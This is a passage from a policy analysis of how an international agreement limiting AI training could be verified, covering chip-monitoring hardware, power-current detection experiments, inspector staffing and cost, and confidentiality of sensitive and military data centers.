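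A Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, could work with existing chips. It adds a secure processor next to the AI chip, for example inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. The processor could compare the AI chip's memory with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Inspectors would have to be present when technicians fitted the FlexHEG to each server. Inspectors could then visit to check a random sample of enclosures.

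### What physical access can replace

Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access "can often substitute" for technology that is not ready. Their clearest example is the location of chips, which inspectors can confirm in person until chips are secure enough for remote checks. Inspectors can also check slow cables by hand while engineers develop devices that would enforce a limit on communication.

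The argument for more inspectors is weaker when the goal is to check how chips are used, because ten inspectors looking at the racks would learn no more than two. Access to code and job records would help more, but a host would probably find that harder to accept than inspectors inside the data center.

The faster engineers develop verification equipment, the sooner it could take over work from inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centers "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. This would involve building special-purpose verification hardware and installing it on site. The table compares that estimate with others.

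| Equipment or method | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and security cameras | Available immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| One version of FlexHEG for existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| On-chip mechanisms | Two to five years | The MIRI agreement, citing Aarne and colleagues (2024) |
| On-chip mechanisms | 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to deploy widely | Ansari, also citing Aarne and colleagues |
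| Verification hardware in data centers | A few years, with serious effort | *Verification for International AI Governance* |
| Network taps and related equipment | Weeks or months to deploy, as a design goal | Cankaya |

The two figures from Aarne and colleagues lead to quite different plans. In Ansari's version, protected chips would take a total of five and a half to eight years to become common. If the plan was for these chips to replace inspectors after two years, inspectors could still be needed for several years beyond that.

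Cankaya's figure of weeks or months is a requirement for the equipment, not a forecast, and it assumes existing supply chains and ready-made components. In a separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists problems that engineers still have to solve. For example, splitting an optical signal weakens it, so the taps may need amplifiers. Manufacturers also have to show that they can produce enough taps to handle a data center's traffic.

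### What existed in late 2026

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), December 1, 2026) surveyed the field and concluded that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. David is not an expert and asks readers for corrections. The survey also concluded that a treaty to pause training at that time would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the tools would later allow the data centers to restart. The survey came two years after Scher and Thiergart's estimate for FlexHEG, although that estimate assumed that someone would do the work.

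The research papers from November 2026 show more progress than that judgment might suggest, at least in the laboratory. Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the current flowing into a chip is enough to reveal hidden training. Kimpson used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable, to record the current during 23.4 hours of idling, training and running finished models. A statistical model learned what the current looked like during the permitted activities, idling and running finished models, and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of training or of ways to hide it.

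Kimpson then tried five ways of disguising training. The system flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, disguised or not. In one test, the chip alternated between hidden training and declared work. The system detected all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. But if every chip at a site with 10,000 raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 1,100 an hour. Since a large training run needs many chips, inspectors could ignore most of these alarms and respond only when many chips raised one together. An operator might then try to spread the training out so that few chips did it at once. Kimpson's results don't show how well the method would work at that scale.

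The experiment also showed that inspectors would need to supervise, in person, the recording from which the system learns what permitted work looks like. If the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the system could later miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work. Inspectors would presumably have to supervise a new recording whenever the site's permitted work changed substantially. An incomplete recording is less dangerous because it causes obvious false alarms. When Kimpson left out idling, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

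Other researchers are working on mathematical proofs of what a model did. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which a company commits to a particular model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules that slow AI development. The proofs would let inspectors check declared responses without seeing the model or visiting the site. But they do not cover chips that produce no declared responses, so inspectors would still need to account for the rest of the site's capacity.

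Another option is for AI companies to log all their computing by purpose, so that outsiders can check how much goes into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They consider ordinary logs too easy to manipulate, but argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to check their example of a company cutting this work from 66% of its computing to 20%. It would not be accurate enough to verify a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, because 6% of what 10,000 H100s can do in a month is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

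Most of these tools would work best if a site were not allowed to train models at all. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in checking only that chips run permitted, finished models. This is probably easier than checking that training stays within agreed limits, and it could support a global pause. Lui supports the research but warns against devoting most technical and political effort to it. Both drafts, for example, allow some supervised training. Kimpson's system would therefore raise an alarm during both permitted and prohibited runs, and inspectors would have to find out which kind had triggered it.

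### Remote monitoring first

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) proposes an inspection system that relies mainly on remote monitoring. The proposal came out of a two-day research event organized by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. A new international organization would run a "Global AI Monitoring Network" that collects data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with measurements that operators volunteer.

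On-site inspections would come second. Inspectors would visit when the network detected an anomaly or a member state asked them to, and would make routine visits to "top-tier facilities". The proposal does not define these facilities or specify how often inspectors would go there. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have tended not to request one when a great power protected the suspect.

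Andersson Sundén and colleagues base the design on 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties used their own inspectors for 95% of the mechanisms, and international organizations provided inspectors for 4.9%. In treaties with more members, international organizations provided inspectors for 47.4%. Inspectors from international organizations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one party to another. All ten clauses that protected states' own surveillance, such as satellites, were in two-party treaties.

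The percentages are consistent with 18 of 38 mechanisms in the larger treaties and 3 of 61 in the two-party ones. If those counts are right, the finding about remote monitoring is based on only about 21 institutional mechanisms, several of which may come from the same treaty. The data also record what negotiators agreed to but not whether it worked. They offer some support for the MIRI agreement's provision for American and Chinese inspectors to check each other, since pairs of rivals have usually done it that way.

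Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that AI differs from weapons in ways that limit the comparison. Chemical inspectors can check whether a banned substance is present, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas the inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely remained in place since 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect recruitment to be difficult.

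The proposal is partly modeled on the worldwide network that detects nuclear tests. An underground explosion sends out shock waves that distant stations can record, but a prohibited training run has no such signal. If an operator replaced customers' work with training and kept the chips at full power, grid data would show no change. Routine visits might then be the main safeguard at the sites that can finish a run in hours. Sensors inside the server rooms would make remote monitoring much more convincing, but they would require far more access than grid data does.

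### Whether people or equipment should come first

Scher and colleagues would start with human inspectors, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also argues for using simple methods first. Inspectors would work alongside employees at laboratories and data centers, question them, examine the hardware and use digital records. The article compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to getting a plane off a runway without air traffic control noticing. This comparison seems to overstate the difficulty if a government is organizing the violation, because it could choose loyal staff and falsify the records.

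Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make remote monitoring the main method from the start. Cankaya also wants to avoid manual inspection where possible, because people cannot check millions of jobs a day and might learn secrets. If an agreement began with large teams of inspectors, its parties might also have to negotiate access twice, first for the people and later for the devices.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight by people, technical proofs and monitoring infrastructure as complementary, but at different levels of maturity. That makes sense, because cameras, seals and power meters could be the main method from the first day at sites where the chips are off, while equipment that identifies what chips are computing at active sites has produced good results only in experiments. An agreement that took effect soon would therefore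 need inspectors at active sites or have to use the switch-off rule there.

Some inspectors would still be needed once the equipment works, because Kimpson's system depends on a recording that hasn't been falsified and Cankaya's needs constant protection. Some would switch from counting chips to guarding the devices that monitor the chips.

None of these proposals sets a test for when the other inspectors could leave. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and exercises in which specialists try to defeat the equipment, and these could provide such a test. A team could stage hidden training runs at a working data center for several months while inspectors were still present. If the equipment detected nearly all the runs and raised few enough false alarms for inspectors to investigate each one, both sides would have evidence for reducing visits.

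## Secrets, sovereignty and sensitive sites

Inspectors and monitoring devices would both be close to secrets that companies and armed forces spend heavily to protect. Scher and colleagues count leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposal.

### What inspectors might learn

Baker and colleagues consider a data center's location much less sensitive than the computing done there. A competitor would gain little from the address, but a full account of the computing would include model weights, training code, training data and customers' requests, which make up much of an AI company's value.

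A training method can be easier to steal than a model's weights. A large model's weights can fill 100 gigabytes, so a thief needs a storage device or a fast connection. A training method may fit in a paragraph, and an inspector who has read the code could remember it. Under the MIRI agreement, a company with a secret method would presumably have to describe it before any inspector arrived, because training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on the technical body's whitelist.

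Customer data raises legal as well as commercial problems. Scher and colleagues mention health information, classified data and banking records, any of which could turn up in training data. At a military site, even the level of activity could be revealing. If an intelligence agency's chips suddenly ran at full power every night for a week, a foreign inspector might guess, without reading any files, that an operation was coming.

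Inspectors would also see how a site protects itself, including where the guards stand and which equipment is out of date, and hackers could later use that knowledge. According to Belfield, no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels in September 2024. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a capable government requires stronger security.

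### Visits, permanent posts and installed devices

A hidden transmitter that could read a model's weights and send out one megabit per second would leak 3.6 gigabytes during an eight-hour visit, or about 4% of a 100-gigabyte model. If an inspector brought it to work every day, it would send out the whole model in 28 days. The same transmitter inside a monitoring device that ran all the time would take a little over nine days.

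Keeping visits short does not protect against cruder methods. An inspector who managed to plug in a drive that writes one gigabyte per second could copy the model in under two minutes. An escort would do more to prevent this than a time limit.

| Arrangement | Main exposure | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional visit | The site's layout and any records that inspectors review | Escorts, and a search of inspectors' equipment |
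| Permanent presence | Daily routines, changes in activity, and contact with employees whom inspectors could recruit as spies | Escorts at all hours, and limits on where inspectors go |
| Installed equipment | Continuous measurements, or the data itself if the device is a network tap | Designs that both sides have examined, and no outside connection |

Baker and colleagues warn that a monitoring device could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest that all parties use the same simple, published designs, and that hosts scan the devices and take a random sample apart. Keeping the devices off the internet would make it hard for them to send secrets out, or for a foreign government to send a harmful command to thousands of them at once. But someone might then have to visit more often to collect the readings.

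Less frequent visits can also be more intrusive. An inspector who comes once a year has to reconstruct a year's work from stored code, data and logs, while one who comes every day to check seals and low-bandwidth cables might never open a file. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors spent years outside missile plants they could not enter. New START inspectors came only for short visits, but their hosts opened the front ends of missiles for them.

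A measurement may also reveal more later than it did when the host agreed to it. Daley points out that better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also lets them infer things unrelated to compliance. A power reading that seems harmless today might later show how large a model is. The host could insist on less detailed readings, but inspectors would be more likely to miss hidden training.

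### What the protections cost in assurance

Article IV of the MIRI agreement gives the technical body's staff access to all the data for a declared training run. They can see it only under supervision, with a log of what they look at and safeguards against copying. A host that watches inspectors work also learns what they suspect. If the inspectors keep opening files from one project, its managers have time to prepare an explanation.

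Supervision also raises the practical problem of whose computers to use. The data for a large training run can contain trillions of words, so inspectors would have to search it with software. They could not fully trust results from the host's computers, and the host would be reluctant to let them search the data on a foreign computer and then take that computer out of the building.

Article IV also bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data away. This makes large thefts harder but leaves inspectors with little evidence. If a Chinese inspector reports a forbidden method in an American company's code and the company deletes the file that evening, other governments have only the inspector's report to go on. Inspectors could take home a hash of the file as evidence, but a ban on removing "data" might cover hashes too. The two sides could instead keep a copy of the file on site in a safe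 with two locks.

Article XIII denies governments access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. This ban does not apply to the technical body, which can ask for copies of a model, including the finished version. Yet Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A lawyer could argue that Article XIII prevails because it deals specifically with models, but a company would probably want the treaty to settle this explicitly.

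Article X has a similar conflict over challenge inspections. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and report only what is pertinent to the agreement. But the technical body has to share all its inspection results with both governments, so only the inspectors' discretion limits what those governments see. Stricter limits would protect hosts better, but would prevent Washington and Beijing from checking the inspectors' conclusions for themselves. Under the book treaty, other members learn about a training run only if the agency finds a violation, so they have to trust the agency's judgment.

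Baker and colleagues describe a technical filter called Confidential Computing. A chip runs a test that both sides have approved, on data that only the host can see, and releases only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, though Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break current versions.

If the filter worked and each result were a yes or a no, a million results a day would contain at most 125 kilobytes. Leaking a 100-gigabyte model that way would take almost 2,200 years. A page describing a training method could still get out in a day, so the host would need to check the content of the results as well as their quantity. Inspectors would get answers only to the questions they thought to ask. The host could prepare for questions it knew in advance, but would worry about what inspectors might extract with questions it had not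 seen.

The MIRI agreement also requires both the inspected government and the one that requested a challenge inspection to approve the inspectors. The inspected government could use this rule to keep out suspected spies or the specialists most likely to find a violation.

### Military and intelligence data centers

Under Article VII, sensitive sites might admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas and rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues include this option because armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. Some of their data centers also exceed the 16-chip threshold without doing any AI work. Scher and colleagues still want verification that none of these sites is being used for dangerous AI.

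Sites with the strongest reasons for secrecy would depend on automated checks, which are the least proven methods. Equipment that identifies what active chips are computing has worked only in experiments. Baker and colleagues note that a government planning to cheat will choose the part of the system least likely to catch it. If military sites had the weakest checks, the government would put a prohibited run there, and strict inspections of commercial sites would not reveal it.

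Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program in buildings next to facilities that IAEA inspectors were visiting. The inspection system concentrated on declared facilities. According to Baker, the discovery of this program led governments to give inspectors much wider access.

Scher and colleagues concede that lighter rules for some sites could also seem unfair. Their draft does not define a sensitive site. India, which would have no veto, might see the technical body apply lighter rules to an American military site while demanding full access to an Indian one.

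The IAEA tried to avoid such complaints by applying the same rules to every country it inspected. The nuclear powers also volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection, and Baker reports that this was critical in easing other countries' fears of a competitive disadvantage. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons, so verifying it does not require access to their weapons sites. The MIRI agreement bans large training runs by everyone, including the American and Chinese armed forces, so opening only commercial data centers would leave much of that ban unverified.

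Moving the AI chips to separate buildings could reduce the conflict. Article V asks states to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computers. An intelligence agency could house its AI chips where inspectors could examine them without going near its archives. Scher and colleagues think separation is not strictly necessary and may be too inconvenient in general, but it seems worth the trouble at secret sites.

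Under an Additional Protocol to a nuclear safeguards agreement, a state that cannot admit inspectors to certain locations must try to meet their requirements at a neighboring location or by other means. For a data center, this might mean letting inspectors measure the power supply from outside, which would reveal less about what the chips are computing.

START I let either side suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. The same exception would be much more dangerous in an AI agreement, because a large site could complete a prohibited training run before the crisis ended.

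### Objections and replies

Governments have long worried that inspectors will act as spies. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the talks that produced the SALT I agreements of 1972, so the two sides relied on satellites and other remote methods. It accepted inspections in the INF Treaty of 1987.

Baker describes the precautions that made nuclear inspections acceptable. Hosts searched inspectors' equipment and escorted them throughout their visits. Cameras did not transmit live pictures to other countries. Soft covers let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design. According to an IAEA report that Baker quotes, nobody had substantiated a leak of inspection information since 1970, and no government had complained of one.

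Baker concludes that secrecy concerns about AI chips would be similarly manageable if researchers first developed secure inspection methods that protect private data. This condition matters because software is easier for an inspector to copy than a centrifuge, and the methods for checking software without exposing it are still immature.

A government might also fear that a register of data centers would give its enemies a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But the MIRI agreement makes the fear more reasonable, because Article XII permits cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes to stop a state from developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues consider this threat a useful deterrent. They also think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large sites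 are, so the register would reveal more about smaller ones.

Remote shutdown is harder to reconcile with national sovereignty. Article VII allows devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. At first, the United States and China would be the council's only members, so they could jointly decide to cut off AI services that hospitals and banks in other countries use. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder design, in which the host's own chips issue the licenses that other chips need to keep working, and the inspecting side only watches. A foreign government would then know about a violation but could not stop it by withholding a license.

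Companies with the best technology have the most to lose from leaks. In the nuclear talks, Japan pressed for especially strict confidentiality rules for inspectors. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, and an AI agreement could adopt the same rule.

Penalties would reassure companies less if the inspectors worked for a rival government. The MIRI agreement's approval rule would require a French laboratory planning a mid-sized training run to show its code to representatives of the United States and China, the two countries that lead the industry. Article IX could also place American and Chinese auditors inside selected organizations, including former AI research groups. An independent inspectorate, like the one in the book treaty, would avoid much of this problem if companies trusted it.

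### How much certainty governments would demand

Daley thinks attempts to solve one verification problem can make another worse. Showing inspectors more exposes more of the host's secrets, but showing them less leaves doubts that domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better analysis does not end this cycle, because it also extracts more secrets from the same data.

During the 1963 test-ban talks, seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. But according to Daley, each side based its proposed number of inspections on a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not on a technical calculation.

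In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), an essay co-written with James McKeon, Panda also considers politics the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification and urges AI specialists to avoid worst-case thinking. Nuclear inspectors work with unresolved questions. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with both a standard agreement and an Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

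A good reply to Panda's advice is that the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of nuclear material before a state can build a weapon, whereas Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. If they are right, governments should tolerate much less uncertainty about AI than they do about nuclear material. But the MIRI agreement's 10²⁴ FLOP limit is deliberately well below the level they expect to be dangerous, so missing one run just above it would not necessarily be a catastrophe.

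Governments could also decide in advance how to respond to doubtful evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating, applying more intrusive checks to the suspicious activity, and temporarily shutting down the chips if necessary. Daley proposes that governments agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. A host might then accept light inspections at a military site because it would know what could trigger stricter ones.

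Such agreements need precise wording, and Panda calls definitions and procedures "really annoying (and critical)". The MIRI agreement leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. It does not define "pertinent" information, so a host and an inspector could both follow the text in good faith and still disagree about whether a file was off limits.

### What trials could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers can test, such as whether a monitoring device leaks data, how much a power reading reveals about a model, and whether inspectors can find a violation under supervised access. For example, researchers could hide both invented trade secrets and staged violations in a working data center. If inspectors found nine out of ten violations but also worked out half the secrets, negotiators would know that the inspection method needed to protect secrets better.

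Belfield recommends pilot projects to develop inspections that do not accidentally reveal information. Panda would start the technical work even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange among verification experts. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988 with two Joint Verification Experiments, the first at the Nevada nuclear test site.

Trials cannot show how many leaked secrets a government should accept for a better chance of catching a rival. They also cannot show whether foreigners should be allowed into an intelligence agency's data center, whether a foreign council should be allowed to switch off a country's chips, or whether special rules for military sites are fair. The leading country might refuse to join even if inspection methods were perfect. As Daley notes, a government that expects a small lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage has little reason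 to let its rivals see what it is doing.

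## Staff, cost and readiness

In Appendix H of the 2023 study, Baker compares the cost of inspecting AI chips with the cost of the IAEA's nuclear inspections. Baker concludes that the direct costs, meaning the inspectors' work and the interruptions to facilities, would be "lower than or roughly similar to" those of the IAEA. Baker uses "roughly similar" for anything less than ten times as large.

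### The comparison with nuclear inspections

The appendix compares the number of inspections, the number of items examined and the production lost, but does not put a price on inspections. Baker measures the items examined and the production lost against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because a richer world can afford more checks.

| Per year | Nuclear inspections | AI chip inspections |
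|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 2,900 | No figure, but 100 to 1,000 large data centers to visit |
| Items examined | 165,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 |
| Production lost, as a share of gross world product | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The 165,000 items are 25,000 seals plus a rough estimate of 140,000 other items. For that estimate, Baker assumes that inspectors take a full inventory at 80% of about 700 nuclear facilities and examine 250 items each time. The chip figures come from Baker's sampling formula, applied to a pool of 2.5 billion chips.

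To estimate the lost production, Baker assumes that nuclear plants, whose sales make up 0.4% of gross world product, lose two days a year to inspections. For AI, Baker again assumes that a violation takes at least 10,000 chips for a year. Inspectors must examine 0.023% of all chips for a 90% chance of detection, however many chips exist. Baker also assumes that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day, and that AI chips produce the world's entire output. The loss is 0.023% × 100 ÷ 365, or 0.006% of gross world product. The assumption about output makes this figure much too high.

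A strict agreement would need to detect violations much smaller than the assumed 10,000 H100s. At the speeds Scher and colleagues use, that many chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, roughly 300 times the limit in the book treaty and the MIRI agreement. Just 32 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. If the formula assumes a violation of 32 chips instead of 10,000, inspectors have to examine about 7% of all chips every year, and the lost production rises from 0.006% to about 2%. Switching off one server of eight chips for each examination, instead of 100 chips, would reduce the loss to 0.16%, still about 70 times the nuclear figure.

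The large number of chips, however, could increase the inspection workload. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart put the number of high-performance AI chips in the low millions, far fewer than 2.5 billion. With 3 million H100s, checking 7% a year would mean about 216,000 checks, not much more than the IAEA's 165,000 items. But *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites a forecast that the world's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years. That would require about 2.2 million checks a year, or 13 times the IAEA's total, whether the growth came from more chips or faster ones.

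Baker's conclusion therefore looks sound for a limit around 10²⁶ FLOP and doubtful for 10²⁴. It also assumes that chips carry reliable devices that record or restrict their use, so that inspectors only have to look for tampering. It leaves out the cost of designing and making those devices.

The appendix also does not estimate how many hours inspectors would spend at data centers. The nearest figure, from an IAEA publication cited in a footnote, is that a full inventory at a large nuclear facility takes up to 10 inspectors 7 to 14 days. With all 10, that is 70 to 140 days of work. If a yearly inventory of a data center took as long, and an inspector worked 220 days a year, 100 sites would need 32 to 64 inspectors and 1,000 sites would need 320 to 640. Travel and report writing would add to this. The IAEA had somewhat more than 232 inspectors in 2021, according to Shavit, so yearly inventories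 would require an agency of broadly comparable size.

### How many sites inspectors would have to cover

Baker took the range of 100 to 1,000 large data centers from several estimates and presumed that far fewer held cutting-edge AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, which is near the middle of that range. They estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, so a 10-megawatt site could run about 7,700.

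The estimate is old for a fast-growing industry. If capacity grew tenfold and the average site stayed the same size, there would be 5,000 such sites instead of 500. But companies can also add chips by building larger sites, which doesn't increase the number of sites to inspect. One analyst Baker cites thought the number of large data centers had doubled in five years, growing much more slowly than computing.

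The drafts' 16-chip threshold is a bigger problem for Baker's count, because a 10-megawatt site can hold about 480 times as many chips. Scher and Thiergart report tens of thousands of data centers worldwide and expect only a small fraction to house AI chips. If 5% of 40,000 data centers did, inspectors would have 2,000 sites to cover, and server rooms in universities and offices might add many more. At the IAEA's pace of 2,900 inspections a year, each of the 2,000 sites would get about three visits every two years.

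Nuclear inspections today are not much more frequent. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, an average of roughly 2.3 per facility. Their count of facilities is almost twice the number Baker uses, probably because it includes smaller locations.

### What a permanent presence would take

Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five employees. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and leave, illness and training raise the number to about five. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would verify compliance separately. If each kept one post at every site, a site would need about ten inspectors, and 100 sites, a number used only for illustration, would need about 1,000.

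That would be about four times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021 and ten times as many as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectorate Andersson Sundén and colleagues put at about 100. Routine visits would need far fewer people. If a joint team of four spent two days at each of the 100 sites every month, the visits would take 9,600 inspector-days a year, the work of about 44 inspectors.

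One post per country may also be too few. For gate monitoring under the INF Treaty, the United States stationed thirty inspectors, enough to staff six posts around the clock, at a single Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. If both countries sent that many inspectors to each of 100 data centers, they would need 6,000. Even with only one post per country, escorting both inspectors on duty at every site would require another 1,000 people from the host.

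The inspectors' pay would be small compared with the cost of the chips. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. At those rates, 1,000 inspectors would earn $80 million to $130 million a year. If each of the 100 sites held 10,000 H100s, the chips would have cost about $30 billion in total. Even if housing, travel and administration tripled the bill for inspectors, it would come to little more than 1% of the cost of the chips each year.

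For a room with 24 H100s, by contrast, ten inspectors would cost at least $800,000 a year to guard chips worth about $750,000.

### Moving chips to fewer sites

The number of round-the-clock posts depends much more on how many sites there are than on how many chips. The table below applies the same rule of ten inspectors per site to 100,000 H100s in different arrangements.

| Where the 100,000 chips are | Sites | Inspectors |
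|---|---|---|
| One campus | 1 | 10 |
| Sites with 1,000 chips each | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rooms with 24 chips each | 4,167 | About 42,000 |

A campus with 100,000 chips would need more than two posts, but even with 20 posts it would need only 100 inspectors. This is the main practical reason for Article V's limit on spreading chips over many places. Scher and colleagues also want chips in fewer places so that they are easier to watch, and to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Baker suggests keeping the number of sites down in another way, by requiring authorization for data centers with cutting-edge AI chips and limiting how many states can authorize them.

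Under the plan in an appendix to the MIRI agreement, sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are if their owners added security and monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips to shared facilities. The plan does not specify what happens to sites in between. Some countries might first have to build more data center space. The US government could take private property for public purposes, but the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners.

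Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of this kind of centralization as "medium", meaning that it would take significant effort to carry out. It would also temporarily increase the demand for inspectors, who may observe every transfer of chips, so emptying 1,000 small rooms could require 1,000 trips.

Consolidation also has a security drawback. A room with 24 H100s would take about 16 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but the 100,000 chips on one campus could do it in under three hours. A state that consolidated its chips would therefore need fewer inspectors, but it would create the kind of site where occasional visits are least useful. Consolidation still seems worthwhile if the inspectors it frees move to the large site, because 100 people could watch one campus closely but could hardly visit 4,000 rooms.

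Scher and Thiergart point out that verification would also be easier if fewer countries had large numbers of chips, since fewer governments would have to cooperate. This is harder to ask for than moving chips within a country, because a country whose chips are abroad depends on another government to keep them running. A company that moves its chips domestically can still rely on its own country's courts.

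### Pay and recruitment

Inspectors' pay could be too low to attract the right people, even though it would be a small part of the cost of AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare the $80,000 to $130,000 that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn. Arms control agencies have usually recruited from fields with few private employers, but companies would probably want to hire the same people as an AI inspectorate. The OPCW makes its own staffing harder by limiting service to seven years, which already causes it to lose expertise.

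Most inspection tasks don't require such engineers. People who have worked as data center technicians could count chips, read serial numbers, check seals and follow cables. Electricians could install and calibrate power meters. Looking for altered chips takes hardware security specialists, but a small group of them could examine a sample in a laboratory. The posts staffed day and night mostly involve guarding equipment and responding to alarms, so technicians could do most of the work in the 1,000-inspector example.

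AI engineers are most clearly needed to check training code against the MIRI agreement's whitelist. A developer using a forbidden method would try to disguise it as an ordinary one, and an inspector without experience training large models would probably miss it. Engineers would also be useful for investigating suspicious job records, questioning researchers and working as auditors inside AI organizations.

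The number of engineers could be small. Suppose developers around the world submit 1,000 runs a year, and one American and one Chinese engineer each spend five days on every submission. That is 10,000 days of work a year, or about 45 full-time engineers. At $1 million each, they would cost $45 million a year, roughly half as much as the 1,000 inspectors. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, so the two governments would need to hire about 1% as many. If developers submitted 20,000 runs a year, the governments would need 900 engineers at the same five days each, and recruitment could become the main limit on how much training the agreement allowed in practice.

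The pay gap might also shrink once an agreement took effect. A ban on the largest training runs would reduce demand for people who can carry them out, and Scher and colleagues expect that some experts could lose their jobs. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. An inspectorate could similarly hire AI engineers who would otherwise be tempted to work on a secret project. But it would need some of them before the agreement began, while companies were still paying full salaries. Companies might also object to a former competitor's engineer reading their code, particularly if that engineer could return to the industry a few years later.

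AI systems could take over part of the code review. Barnett and colleagues gave "automated auditors" their lowest readiness rating in July 2025. AI has become much better at reading code since then, so the technical obstacle is probably smaller. Each government would still have to trust the AI system that reviewed the code, or run its own.

### What the readiness ratings cover

The table compares how three studies rate inspections and the means of finding out what chips have computed.

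| Study | Visits to check chips | Continuous monitoring | Finding out what chips computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | High feasibility, under a year | High feasibility, under two years for watching the perimeter and gates | Medium feasibility, one to five years for partial reruns |
| Barnett and colleagues, July 2025 | High | High | Low for mechanisms on the chip |
| Ansari, April 2026 | Currently deployable | Not possible through inspections alone | Proof of training still requires research |

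These ratings are not fully independent, because Aaron Scher is an author of the first two studies and Ansari cites the second in support of the rating for physical inspection. Ansari describes the ratings as one author's reading of the literature, not a formal survey of experts. Ansari reports that Wasil and colleagues were slightly more cautious, expecting physical inspections to need some further research but no fundamental breakthrough. Still, the agreement is easy to believe, because people have long counted and guarded valuable objects.

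A "high" rating from Barnett and colleagues means only that there are no technological hurdles. It doesn't depend on how many data centers need inspecting or whether any inspectors have been hired. Ansari does mention the staffing problem, describing physical inspections as labour-intensive and difficult to expand to many sites.

Scher and colleagues want monitoring at the largest data centers to include international inspectors from the first day, so they list training personnel among the preparations that states should make before the agreement takes effect. If 100 sites were large enough and each needed ten inspectors from the start, the two governments would need to have all 1,000 on their payrolls by then.

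Inspectors also need a legal right to enter. Most AI data centers are private property, and a government that signs a treaty may still need a domestic law requiring companies to admit foreign inspectors. The United States passed such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, the year after the convention took effect. A similar delay would far exceed the AI drafts' 120-day deadline for declaring sites. Baker lists the wish to avoid new legislation as one of the pressures on negotiators of nuclear inspections.

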